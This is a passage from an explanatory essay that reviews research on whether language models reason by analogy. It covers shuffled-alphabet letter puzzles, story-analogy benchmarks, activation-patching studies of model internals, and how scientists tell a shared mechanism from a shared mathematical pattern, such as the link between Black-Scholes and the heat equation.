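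Replacing digits with symbols hardly changed the models' performance, which counts in their favour. But the researchers had to leave out the grids in which digits rise or fall, because the symbols had no order. Solving the remaining grids depended on which symbols were the same and how sets of them combined, both of which are visible in the grid. In the letter puzzles that gave models trouble, solvers could get the order only from a separate list.

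The results for the stories were weaker but more interesting, because the stories involved causes. In one, a mule sees some pears, suspects that they are rotten, wants to find out, can't reach them and is disappointed. In the analogous story, a girl suspects that some records are bad, wants to buy them to find out, can't afford them and is disappointed. In the other candidate story, the girl wants the records, can't afford them, and gets over it by deciding that they are probably boring. The events are much the same, but their order and causes are different.

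GPT-4 picked the right story in all 18 problems when that story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. The data from the original GPT-3 study showed the same bias, with GPT-4 getting 16 right in one order and 11 in the other. People scored 78% in both orders. The order of the stories doesn't change which one is the better analogy, so part of GPT-4's score didn't come from recognizing analogies.

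Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right story often followed the original sentence by sentence, so a solver could choose it by matching the wording and ignoring the causes. When they rewrote the right stories to remove this clue, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%, which shows that both had been getting some help from the wording. With 18 stories, the difference between the two drops could be chance. GPT-4 still did about as well as people after the rewriting, so this test gives no reason to think it is worse than people at recognising shared causes.

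All the models in these experiments came from OpenAI. The title of the journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), reflects this, whereas the draft's title referred to large language models in general.

### Whether code removes an obstacle or supplies the ability

GPT-4 on its own scored only 21.7% on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles, but it matched people when Webb and colleagues let it write and run code. Letting it reason in words before answering also helped, but it still scored well below people. As a control, the researchers left the code tool available but told GPT-4 not to use it, and its score fell to 22.5%. The improvement therefore came from running code, not from a hidden instruction that OpenAI had attached to the tool.

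Their draft includes a full transcript of GPT-4 solving the k w b f puzzle above. It first wrote a short program to look up each source letter's position in the list. Counting from zero, q a h v became 12 13 14 15 and q a h m became 12 13 14 17. GPT-4 found that the first three numbers had stayed the same and the last had gone up by 2. It wrote a second program to get the letter two places after f, and answered k w b t. Nobody had told it to use code or suggested that positions mattered.

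There is good evidence that GPT-4 had not memorised the answers. It explained its correct answers accurately, although the published puzzles came with neither explanations nor code. Webb and colleagues also made up a second shuffled alphabet and got nearly the same results.

It is harder to say whether the code removed an obstacle or did the part that GPT-4 couldn't do. Lewis and Mitchell take the second view, because the numbers turned an unfamiliar order into a familiar one, and they deny that a solver needs to number the letters. Webb and colleagues agree that the numbers made the order familiar, but they reject Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion because people also solve hard problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and GPT-4 did the recasting itself.

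The steps in the worked example help to separate the claims. With or without code, GPT-4 had to see which letter had changed, find the matching letter in the target, and realise that positions in the list mattered. The code took over the other two steps, finding how two letters are related and applying that relation to a new letter. GPT-4 could already apply the relation for neighbouring letters, since it could name the letter after any given one, but it was very bad at finding how two letters are related. When Webb and colleagues asked it how far apart two letters of the shuffled alphabet were, for distances of up to two places in either direction, it was right 10.8% of the time.

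They treat this as a failure of counting, and it may be one. But an analogy starts with working out how the parts of the source are related, so it is odd to class that as a mere supporting skill, like eyesight or typing. GPT-4 could follow relations in an unfamiliar alphabet with code but mostly could not without it, and the skill it lacked is nearly central to the task.

The draft also reports that, even with the tool, GPT-4 got nine out of ten puzzles wrong when they extended a sequence at an interval of 2. In those nine it treated the interval as 1 without running code to measure it, and the only puzzle it got right was the one where it did measure. Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence that counting was the bottleneck. It also shows that GPT-4 didn't reliably detect when its first impression needed checking.

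A scientist can give a model code, and may not care which part of the system produces the answer. But this method relies on an exact list that turns every relation into a difference between two numbers, and nobody has such a list for the relation between a brain and a planet.

### Eight-year-olds and unfamiliar symbols

Young children should struggle to follow relations in an unfamiliar alphabet if doing so takes unusual skill at counting. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave short letter puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. Each participant and model attempted five puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then five with the same or similar rules in the Greek alphabet, and five using a made-up list of keyboard symbols. The researchers told the children that the new characters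 were secret code letters.

| Average accuracy | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did far better than the children with the familiar alphabet and much worse with the symbols. The children did no worse as the characters became less familiar. A ranking based only on the ordinary alphabet would have put most of these models above an eight-year-old and overstated their ability with unfamiliar material.

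Stevenson and colleagues then tested each rule separately. All four models could repeat a letter in any alphabet, which a solver can do without knowing the order of the characters. With the symbols, they had trouble moving back one place or ahead two. Missing knowledge explains some of this, since several models also had trouble naming the symbol two places ahead when asked directly. But it doesn't explain all of it, because Claude 3.5 could name nearby characters about equally well in all three alphabets and still got worse at the analogies as the alphabets became less familiar.

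The models also made different mistakes from people. Shown that a b becomes a c c, they sometimes changed g h to g c c, copying the c where most people would move to the next letter and write g i i. Between 5% and 21% of the models' answers were literal copies like this. Neither the children nor the adults made this mistake, but the children's mistakes were often much further from the expected answer. For one puzzle with a four-letter answer, three children wrote "m m". An eight-year-old who gets confused may give up on analogy altogether, whereas a model tends to produce something that looks nearly right, which would be harder for a reader checking its work to catch.

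The comparison was slightly uneven. The researchers limited each model's reply to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), so it had no room to work through a puzzle before answering, while the children could take their time. But the models got a worked example that the children didn't, and they could see their own earlier answers. The results fairly reflect how these models answered immediately, but they provide little evidence of what a model can do when it reasons at length, as newer models routinely do.

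### Newer models on the shuffled alphabet

Long and colleagues tested five newer models in 2026 with the same six types of puzzle and a single shuffled alphabet taken from the reply by Webb and colleagues. They gave each configuration of a model 1,200 puzzles, 100 of each type at each interval. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has a setting for how much it reasons before answering, and the main comparison used the high setting. The other four models, from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, ran on their default settings.

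| Accuracy | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort (OpenAI) | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues averaged 51.5% at interval 2. GPT-5.4 scored nearly twice that, missing 16 of 600 puzzles. GLM-5.3 did much worse than GPT-5.4, and its accuracy halved when the interval grew from 1 to 2.

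Long and colleagues don't mention a code tool. If GPT-5.4 had none, then reasoning at length gave it the benefit that GPT-4 got from running code, and whether code is a fair aid matters much less than it did. GPT-5.4's accuracy did depend on effort. At the low setting it scored 89.33% at interval 1, slightly below Kimi-K3. But across companies, models that took longer were not reliably more accurate. GLM-5.3 did worst even though it took the longest over each puzzle, about 64 seconds against 11 for GPT-5.4 at high effort.

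The averages include some much lower scores. At interval 2, Kimi-K3 repaired only 48% of the sequences with a wrong letter, while averaging about 93% on the other five types. Qwen3.8-27B repaired 3%. Marking may partly explain these low scores, because Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each puzzle, and repair puzzles often allow another. Webb and colleagues had earlier examined the ten mistakes GPT-4 made on repairs at interval 2 and found that all ten followed a valid alternative rule. A model that scores 3% may therefore be consistently following a different relation from the one the examiners expected.

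All the puzzles used the same shuffled alphabet, which Hodel and West published with their puzzles in 2023, so newer models may have seen it in training. Reshuffling the alphabet for each puzzle would have been easy and would have made the high scores much more convincing. The models also had unequal computing budgets. GPT-5.4 ran at high effort and the others at their makers' default settings, so the table doesn't show which model would do best with equal resources. The human average comes from a different study whose participants scored low, which makes it easy to beat. Adults who took the simpler puzzles by Stevenson and colleagues scored close to 90%.

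GPT-5.4's scores are impressive even with these reservations, but current models vary greatly in this ability, so a scientist can't assume that any particular one has it.

### From letter puzzles to science

A model that scores 97% on these puzzles can work out a rule from one example and apply it to new material, at least when the question contains everything it needs. This is part of analogical reasoning, and a model that couldn't do it even in plain words would be a poor guide to whether the relations in one field also hold in another.

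But the puzzles remove most of what makes a scientific analogy difficult. For one thing, the experimenter supplies the source. Webb and colleagues made the tumour problem slightly harder by adding two unrelated stories. GPT-3 had solved the problem after reading about a general who splits up his army, but with the extra stories it went back to its original answer of injecting a radiation source. It used the general's story again only after they told it to consider the earlier stories. People do the same. If two irrelevant stories can keep a model from using a source in its prompt, then choosing the right source from all of science is a different kind of task, and scores on shuffled-alphabet puzzles don't measure it.

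The experimenter also supplies the relations. The list gives the order of the letters, which is all there is to know about them. A scientist starts with two messy subjects and has to decide which of their features to describe. The earthquake proposal went wrong here because describing both signals as waves hid the difference in their travel times. A model could keep to the relations perfectly and still carry such an omission into its conclusion.

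Nothing in the alphabet can prove an answer false, either. Suppose that x k l y w becomes x y l k w in the shuffled alphabet, and the target is h r q a j. Someone who thinks the rule is to sort the letters will answer j r q a h, while someone who thinks it is to swap the second and fourth letters will answer h a q r j. Both rules fit the example, but the experimenters count sorting as correct because it is more abstract and people tend to prefer it. In science, researchers can test an analogy against its target, which is how they found that heat is not conserved like a fluid.

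Every puzzle also has an answer, and its rule always applies to the target, so the puzzles don't test whether a model would say that an analogy breaks down. That may be the most useful thing a model could tell a researcher with a limited budget. GPT-5.4's score of 99.17% doesn't show whether it would notice such cases or force a mapping onto them.

For similar reasons, a low score doesn't prove that a model's scientific analogies are bad. Tracking positions in a scrambled list is awkward for a program trained to continue ordinary text, and proposing an analogy between brains and earthquakes doesn't require it. GLM-5.3 could fail most of the harder letter puzzles and still suggest a useful link between two fields that its training data covers well. Tests that use analogies between distant subjects, and studies of what happens inside a model, give more direct evidence of whether it follows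 the relations when it suggests such a link.

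## Analogies between distant subjects, and what happens inside the model

In a far analogy, such as one between earthquakes and brain signals, the source and target share relations but little vocabulary or subject matter. People generally find far analogies harder than near ones, whose subjects also look alike. But Petersen and colleagues cite research in which far analogies did more to help people solve problems in new ways.

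A good test of far analogies needs a tempting wrong answer. Suppose a solver reads a story and must choose which of two others is analogous. One has the same relations in a different setting. The other, a near distractor, has the same setting but different relations. A solver that follows relations will nearly always be right, one that guesses will be right half the time, and one that goes by resemblance will nearly always be wrong. Letter-string puzzles don't distinguish solvers as clearly, because miscounting can also produce a wrong answer. Stories also require the solver to work out causes and motives from ordinary prose.

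### A story about overwork

*ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,096 questions of this general form, some with near distractors and some without. In one of the hardest, Johnny has too much to do at work, and the solver must choose between a story about a woman after a breakup and one about a man who wants a raise.

| | Johnny | The woman | The man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble | Too many projects and short deadlines | Her relationship ends, and she spends days crying in bed | Ten years of hard work without a raise |
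| Response | He keeps working as hard as he can | She lets a friend talk her into going to a party | He asks his boss for a raise |
| Outcome | His boss gives him a raise and his choice of projects | She meets someone, and tomorrow is their second anniversary | His boss refuses, and he decides to slack off |

The man's story has a boss, hard work and a raise, like Johnny's, but it ends badly. The expected answer is the woman's story. To choose it, a solver has to see both the workload and the breakup as trouble and both the raise and the anniversary as rewards, and notice that trouble and reward come in the same order in both stories.

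This match is looser than a scientist would want. Both stories move from trouble to reward, but Johnny earned his raise by working hard, while the woman met her partner by luck. A solver that answers correctly has found a similarity between stories with different settings, but it hasn't necessarily compared what caused the rewards.

### Stories and science in 2023

Sourati and colleagues started with 2,500 short stories that illustrate proverbs, and counted two stories as analogous if they illustrated the same proverb. To find distractors, they had GPT-3.5 list each story's characters, relationships, actions, goals and places. A near distractor had a different proverb but resembled the original in at least three of these five respects. The collection lacked near analogies, so GPT-3.5 drafted some and the researchers edited them.

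| Accuracy | Near analogy, far distractor | Near analogy, near distractor | Far analogy, far distractor | Far analogy, near distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 92.5% | 57.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.1% | 81.3% | 50.4% | 21.7% |
| Text-similarity program | 84.3% | 71.5% | 12.6% | 1.0% |

The human scores come from two research assistants who answered 120 of the questions. The program in the last row simply picks the story whose text is most similar to the original. It scored only 1% partly because the researchers used the same program to find far analogies that looked as different as possible. GPT-4's 29.1% is more informative, because it means that GPT-4 chose the distractor on about seven in ten of the hardest questions, even though the prompt told it to compare the stories' messages. GPT-4 had done about as well as people on the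 stories that Lewis and Mitchell rewrote, but in those stories neither candidate looked much more like the original than the other.

When the researchers showed the models solved examples and had them state each story's proverb before choosing, the GPT models, including GPT-4, gained up to 30 percentage points on far analogies but lost some accuracy on near ones. So at least some of the failures came from following the resemblance by default rather than being unable to find the relation.

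GPT-4's explanations went wrong in several ways. Some were reasonable but didn't support its choice. Others picked up on keywords and missed the point of the original story, or described only the story GPT-4 had chosen. In one original story, a ferocious-looking dog named Max barks at a deaf man but lets him pass unharmed. The matching story was about a sore loser who makes empty threats. GPT-4 instead chose a story about a woman who ignores a friend's messages and later regrets it. It explained that both stories involved a misunderstanding that led to regret, but nobody in the story about Max regrets anything.

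In *Beneath Surface Similarity*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used material closer to science. Five undergraduates from different fields built a benchmark called SCAR, with 400 analogies from 13 fields and about 1,600 pairs of matching parts. In one analogy, the solver gets lists of the parts of a camera and of an eye, and has to match the film to the retina, the diaphragm to the iris, the aperture to the pupil, the camera's lens to the eye's lens, and the black paint inside the camera to the choroid, a dark layer behind the retina. An analogy counts as correct only if the solver matches every pair correctly.

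GPT-4 got 58.5% of the English analogies entirely right, while two graduate students averaged 83.4%. Giving GPT-4 a short background text on each system raised its score to 63%, so some of its mistakes probably came from not knowing enough about the subjects. When models had to pick out the parts from a description instead of being given them, they found relatively few of the researchers' pairs, though some of the other pairs they proposed were reasonable.

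While building the benchmark, Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain why each pair matched. The pairs were already correct, yet only 69% of the explanations were accurate, and the students had to rewrite 495 of them. Scientists use the explanation to decide what else should carry over from the source to the target, so a correct match with a wrong explanation could still lead to a bad experiment.

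Yuan and colleagues also used 700 word analogies from China's civil service examinations, such as "riverbank is to bridge as floor is to stairs". In one test, models completed the analogy. In another, they chose the relation behind the completed analogy, which in this example is "linked by". GPT-4 got both tests right for only 60% of the items it got right in at least one, compared with 99% for people. Completing an analogy was therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could identify its relation.

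### Describing the stories first

Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, divided the work between a language model and a separate program based on structure mapping. The model splits each story into events, such as "Johnny had too many projects", and redescribes each event in general terms, here as "tasks workload". It can also label the event as a struggle, an effort or a gain, and say where it falls in the plot. The program then looks for the best one-to-one match between the two sets of descriptions. It takes two events from each story, *a* and *b* from one and *c* and *d* from the other, and scores them:

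score = ½ [similarity(*a*, *c*) + similarity(*b*, *d*)]

It combines high-scoring matches that don't conflict, adds up their scores, and chooses the candidate story with the higher total.

The formula compares events with events. It does not compare how *a* leads to *b* with how *c* leads to *d*, so any information about causes has to be in the model's descriptions. The program is therefore a rather weak version of Gentner's theory, in which the connections between relations matter most.

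Matching general descriptions instead of the original events raised the system's score on far analogies from 24% to 46% with a small model, Qwen3-8B. But the same model got 52% when simply asked to compare the events and choose a story. On far analogies with near distractors, the best event-by-event matching reached 41%, still worse than guessing. Qwen3-8B beat chance on all four types of question only when it reduced each story to a single phrase, which left no events to match.

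The wording of the task also made a large difference. Qwen3-8B got 88% of the near analogies right when asked which stories had the same message, but only 52% when asked to match the events. A model can evidently do well on these questions without working out which event corresponds to which.

Khojasteh and colleagues traced errors to every stage:

- **Splitting the story into events.** The model left events out, repeated them or invented them. In one case it wrote that a worker had just graduated when the story said a neighbour had.
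- **Describing events generally.** It often stayed too close to the original wording or missed an event's purpose. It described a joke that someone told to get through a difficult time as "message speech". It also often confused the outcomes of earlier events with background conditions, which means that it got the causes wrong.
- **Matching.** The program treated "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" as similar because they share words.

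Some of the trouble came from the tests. In ARN, a story about faithful children matches one about unfaithful children because both illustrate the same proverb. The researchers also used StoryAnalogy, a set of 360 multiple-choice questions about shorter stories. A solver can sometimes find the answer from the grammar, as when "The judge made a sentence for the crime" matches "The doctor made a diagnosis of the disease", which has nearly the same sentence structure.

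Both models in this study have 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so their scores are a poor guide to how the leading models perform. But models still have difficulty with far analogies. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark built for these analogies, reports that people solve its tasks reliably and models do substantially worse.

### How researchers examine a model's calculations

A model can answer any of these questions correctly by using a shortcut, so some researchers study the calculations that produce the answer. They can do this in detail only with models whose weights are publicly available.

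A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, and each of the model's layers updates these lists in turn. Every layer contains attention heads. For each token, a head calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are and adds information from the relevant ones to that token's list. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

Even if a model's internal numbers reflect a relation, such as "author of", the model may not use it. Researchers often test this with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as it should if those numbers carried the relation.

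### Roles in a sequence of random words

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. Taylor Webb, who led the GPT-3 study, is a co-author. The researchers gave the model two examples of a three-token pattern, in which the last token repeated either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB), and had it complete a third example. They chose the tokens at random, so remembering which words usually go together didn't help. Llama3-70B got 95% right.

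They then used patching to find out whether the model represented a token's role separately from the token itself. Here is a shortened version with only one complete example:

| | Complete example | To be completed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (ABA) | moss key moss | tin lamp | tin |
| Run 2 (ABB) | key moss moss | lamp tin | tin |

Both examples end in "moss", and both correct answers are "tin", but the last word repeats the first word in run 1 and the second word in run 2. Copying some internal numbers from run 2 into run 1 tests what those numbers represent. If they represent the word itself, the answer should stay the same, because the word is the same in both runs. If they represent its role as a repeat of the second word, the model should now prefer "lamp".

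Yang and colleagues measured the change as follows, where L(*w*) is the score the model gives to word *w* before patching and L\*(*w*) the score afterwards:

*s* = [L\*(lamp) − L\*(tin)] − [L(lamp) − L(tin)]

A positive *s* means that patching moved the model towards "lamp". This happened when the researchers patched the early layers at the last word of each complete example, or the middle layers at the end of the prompt. In a second experiment, they kept the rule and swapped the two words in the incomplete example. Patching then changed the answer mainly in later layers, which suggests that the numbers in those layers represented the actual word.

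From this they identified three kinds of attention head. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, infer each word's role from which words match. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the roles in the examples to predict the next role. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word with that role in the incomplete example. Other evidence also fits this account, such as the finding that in the early heads the third word drew information from the first word under ABA and from the second under ABB.

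Changing the role changed the answer in the predicted way, which is strong evidence that the model uses a relation. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on such a task also developed symbol abstraction heads, so training can produce these heads without anyone designing them in. But the only relation involved is sameness, which the model can detect from the prompt without any information about moss or lamps.

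### Authors, books and the word "as"

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied relations that do require knowledge. A typical prompt was "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", to be completed with "George Orwell". They excluded prompts if the model didn't know the facts when asked directly. They also excluded prompts that the model could complete without seeing the first author's name (here, Jane Austen), since it might then just be associating *1984* with Orwell.

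They first blocked the last token from using information from certain earlier words. In Qwen2.5-14B, which they report on most fully, blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers noticeably changed the answers. The model therefore uses information stored at those two names, though blocking a word doesn't show which information mattered.

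Researchers tested whether a model's internal numbers for "Jane Austen" encoded her relation to *Persuasion* by copying them into a new prompt that asked, in effect, how *Persuasion* is related to whatever those numbers represent. If the model replied "author of", they counted the relation as present. They found it much more often when the model had solved the analogy than when it had failed, whereas facts about the individual names were present either way. Because the new prompt mentions *Persuasion*, the model might work out the relation at that point, but the difference between successes and failures still needs explaining.

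Lee and colleagues learned more by intervening on the failures in two ways. In one, they replaced the first pair of names with a pair from a successful prompt that used the same relation. This corrected between 32% and 38% of the failures, depending on the model. In the other, they took the failures that remained and copied the numbers for the second name, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of the word "as". That corrected another 26% to 38%. These prompts already contained a first pair that had worked elsewhere, so the model had probably found the relation but failed to apply it to the new name. People mostly struggle to identify a relation, and find it easy to apply once they have.

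The second set of figures is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one. But the intervention did change the answers, which is evidence that models use what they store about the first pair. It also shows that a relation can be present in a model without leading to the right answer.

Using stories from StoryAnalogy, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of individual attention heads to tell analogous stories from distractors that merely shared nouns with the original. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, it was right 82.9% of the time on average. They also counted how many words in two stories were each other's closest match in the model's internal representations. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model correctly chose the analogous story, the original had more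 of these matches with that story than with the distractor. When the model chose the distractor instead, the distractor had more matches in most layers.

That looks a lot like structure mapping, but the researchers didn't intervene on the stories. For stories, the result therefore shows that relational information is present when the model answers correctly, but not that the model uses it to produce the answer.

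### Concepts in a new format

If a model has a general idea of "opposite", it should represent that idea in the same way whether a question is in English or French, and whether or not it is multiple-choice. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write this requirement as

*f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

where *x* is a question, *t* is any change that leaves the concept alone, and *f* is the model's representation of the concept. They tested two sizes of Llama 3.1.

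They began with patching. They gave the model one prompt with proper opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and another with mismatched pairs, such as "house" and "cold". Then they copied the output of individual attention heads from the first run into the second to see which heads helped the model give the right answer. The most helpful heads represented the format of the question as well as the concept. Their output for a multiple-choice question about opposites was closer to their output for a multiple-choice question about categories than to their output for an open question about opposites.

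Opiełka and colleagues next searched for heads whose output depended mainly on the concept, and added the outputs of the best three to form a "concept vector". For opposites and categories, these vectors stayed similar when the language changed and were only slightly less similar when the format changed. But patching many of the heads that represented concepts most clearly had little effect on the answer, and the model sometimes answered incorrectly even when the concept vector was right.

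To test whether the model could use these vectors, the researchers wrote prompts that mixed two tasks. Some examples paired a word with its opposite ("indoor" with "outdoor") and others with its French translation ("noise" with "bruit"), so it was unclear which task the next answer should follow. Adding the concept vector for opposites made the model more likely to give an opposite. This worked best when they multiplied the vector by ten. The experiment shows that a concept vector can influence the answer, but not how much the model relies on it in normal operation.

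Opiełka and colleagues found no such vector for "previous" or "next". The model represented "next" differently for familiar lists such as weekdays than for the item after a star in a row of letters. They link this to models' trouble with letter puzzles. They looked only for a fairly simple kind of shared representation, so a more complicated one may exist. The result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding, because the task in Yang's study depended on sameness, not order.

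### From a working mechanism to a sound analogy

These studies show that at least some language models calculate a relation separately from the things it relates, and that the result affects their answers. This rules out the strongest form of the sceptics' view, that language models only match surface features, but it does not show that the models' scientific analogies can be trusted.

Nobody has shown that the same mechanisms operate when a model compares earthquakes with brain signals. Patching works well on short prompts because researchers can change one relation, keep everything else the same and say in advance what the new answer should be. To do the same with a new scientific analogy, they would have to know which relations matter, which is usually what they are trying to find out.

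Even a perfect mechanism would only guarantee that the conclusion followed from the model's information about the two subjects, which could be wrong. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) mentions the comparison of the atom to a miniature solar system as a familiar but incorrect analogy that a model may have learned. The earthquake proposal also went wrong because the model described brain signals incorrectly, not because it matched the relations incorrectly.

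Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by testing each model only on facts it had learned. This filtering reduced about 50,000 analogies to between 1,733 and 2,600 for each model. It was a sensible way to study reasoning separately from knowledge, but a scientist who asks about a poorly understood target can't filter out the cases where the model lacks relevant knowledge.

False claims about the target can undermine an analogy even when the model maps the relations well. If an analogy depends on three independent claims about the target, each with an 80% chance of being true, and the model maps the relations correctly 95% of the time, the chance that everything is right is 0.95 × 0.8³, or about 49%. A perfect mapping would raise that only to 51%, whereas keeping the mapping at 95% and raising the reliability of each claim to 95% would raise it to 81%.

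Researchers may therefore find it more useful to check the model's description of the target than to study how it mapped the relations. They can ask the model about each claim separately, without mentioning the analogy, and have a specialist in the target field check the answers. The specialist should also look for omissions, since a missing fact can ruin an analogy even when every stated claim is true.

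## How to tell a shared mechanism from a shared pattern

An analogy can mislead even when a specialist finds no mistakes in what the model wrote about the target, because two subjects can behave alike for different reasons, as heat and fluids do. How much a scientist can infer from a similarity depends on what causes it.

### Five grades of likeness

| What source and target share | Example | What a scientist can carry over |
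|---|---|---|
| A word | Engines and economies "overheat" | Nothing without further evidence |
| The shape of a curve | Online videos and hybrid corn spread slowly, then fast, then slowly | A rough forecast, if conditions stay the same |
| Equations, from different causes | Heat in a pipe and the price of a share option | Methods of calculation |
| Large-scale behaviour, for a known reason | Fluids and magnets near a critical point | The large-scale behaviour, but not the small-scale details |
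| Corresponding causes | Iron in a laboratory and iron in the earth's core | The effects of interventions |

An engine overheats when it produces heat faster than its cooling system removes it. Economists say an economy is overheating when people try to buy more than it can produce, and prices rise. A model can easily write a fluent comparison of the two because people describe both in terms of pressure and cooling down, but knowing how a radiator works doesn't help with inflation.

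A shared curve is only slightly better evidence of a shared mechanism than a shared word is. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024) points out that the same S-shaped curve describes YouTube videos that go viral within weeks, the two-decade spread of hybrid seed corn across Iowa, and the spread of Christianity through the Roman Empire. Almost anything that starts slowly, speeds up and then runs out of people to reach will follow this kind of curve.

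Shared equations are much more useful, and option pricing is a good example. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. In *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, Black and Scholes (1973) valued this right by starting from the principle that nobody should be able to make a sure profit by combining options with shares.

In a simplified example from the lecture notes *The Physics of Option Pricing*, a share costs £100 and will be worth either £150 or £75 in a year. A trader buys two-thirds of a share for £66.67 and sells someone an option to buy a whole share for £100 at the end of the year. If the share rises, the trader buys the missing third for £50, hands over the whole share and receives £100, which leaves £50. If it falls, the buyer doesn't use the option, and the trader's two-thirds of a share is worth £50. The trader ends up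 with £50 either way, so if we ignore interest, the option should cost £16.67, the difference between £66.67 and £50. At any other price, somebody could make money without risk.

Nothing in this argument involves heat. But when the share price can move continuously and at random, the same argument leads to the Black-Scholes equation:

∂V/∂t + rS·∂V/∂S + ½σ²S²·∂²V/∂S² = rV

Here V is the value of the option, S the share price, t the time, r the interest rate and σ a measure of how much the share price fluctuates. PlanetMath's *analytic solution of Black-Scholes PDE* solves it by turning it into the equation for heat. One takes out the growth due to interest, replaces the share price with its logarithm (adjusted for its average drift), and counts time backwards from the date the option expires. That leaves

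∂u/∂τ = ½σ²·∂²u/∂z²

where u is the adjusted value, τ the time left and z the adjusted logarithm of the price. For a pipe, u would be the temperature, τ the time and z the position along the pipe, with a constant for the material in place of ½σ².

Physicists have known how to solve this equation since the nineteenth century. The later temperature at any point is an average of the starting temperatures, weighted toward nearby points. The same averaging gives the option's value today if we replace the starting temperatures with what the option will pay at each possible share price.

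The equations are similar partly because both can come from averaging over many small random movements, but the causes differ. If you heat one spot on a pipe, the spots next to it warm up. In the option equation, possible share prices take the place of spots on the pipe. The share has only one actual price at any moment, so nobody can change the option's value at £100 and have that change spread to £101.

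In the fourth grade, the causes also differ, but physicists know why the difference doesn't matter. Under enough pressure, water has a critical point at about 374 °C, above which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. Just below that temperature T_c, the difference between their densities shrinks roughly in proportion to

(T_c − T)^0.33

A magnet whose atoms can point only up or down loses its magnetisation near its own critical temperature with the same exponent. Physicists call this universality. Close to a critical point, fluctuations extend over distances much larger than an atom. In the 1970s, Kenneth Wilson showed that most differences between substances fade when one averages over small blocks of atoms, then over larger blocks, and so on. Systems with the same number of dimensions and the same symmetry end up with the same description.

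Gryb, Palacios and Thébault (2018) argue in *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* that this explanation is strong partly because the same theory explains both why the atomic details of a single fluid make little difference and why fluids and magnets behave alike. A measurement on a fluid can therefore support a prediction about the magnet's exponent, but not about its critical temperature, which depends on the details that the averaging removes.

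*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) gives iron in the earth's core as an example of the last grade. Nobody can take a sample of the core, so researchers squeezed iron between diamonds and heated it with a laser until its pressure and temperature matched those in the cores of planets between the sizes of Mercury and Earth, then measured how well it conducted heat. They still had to justify treating their small samples as representative, but the same material under the same conditions should conduct heat for the same reasons.

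### Borrowing a method and making a causal claim

A researcher who borrows a method from another field needs only the mathematics to be the same. If the equations match, a solution from one field is also correct in the other, whatever the symbols stand for, and the researcher can check it by calculation. To test whether a model grasps such a connection, someone can change the story and keep the mathematics, or change the mathematics and keep the story.

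A causal claim requires a shared mechanism. Let *m* be the mapping from source to target, and *a* an intervention in the source. For every intervention that the researcher cares about,

*m*(the effect of *a* in the source) = the effect of *m*(*a*) in the target

If a drug shrinks tumours in mice, for example, the corresponding dose should shrink the corresponding tumours in people. The equation can fail because the two effects differ or because *m*(*a*) doesn't exist. If *a* is heating one spot on a pipe and the target is a financial option, for instance, no action on the option corresponds to *a*.

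Accurate forecasts from borrowed equations don't show that two fields share a mechanism, though it is easy to assume they do. For example, an analyst might use the equations of epidemics to forecast sales accurately. This wouldn't show that customers influence one another to buy, because a completely different mechanism can produce the same sales.

### One adoption curve, two mechanisms

Suppose that ownership of heat pumps in a town follows an S-shaped curve. A language model notices the resemblance to an epidemic and proposes that households catch the habit from their neighbours. Let *x* be the share of households that own a heat pump and *t* the time in years. The simplest contagion model is

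d*x*/d*t* = 0.5*x*(1 − *x*)

Growth is slow at first because there are few owners to spread the word, and slow at the end because there are few people left to persuade. If half the households own a heat pump in year 10, the solution is the logistic curve

*x*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*t* − 10)/2))

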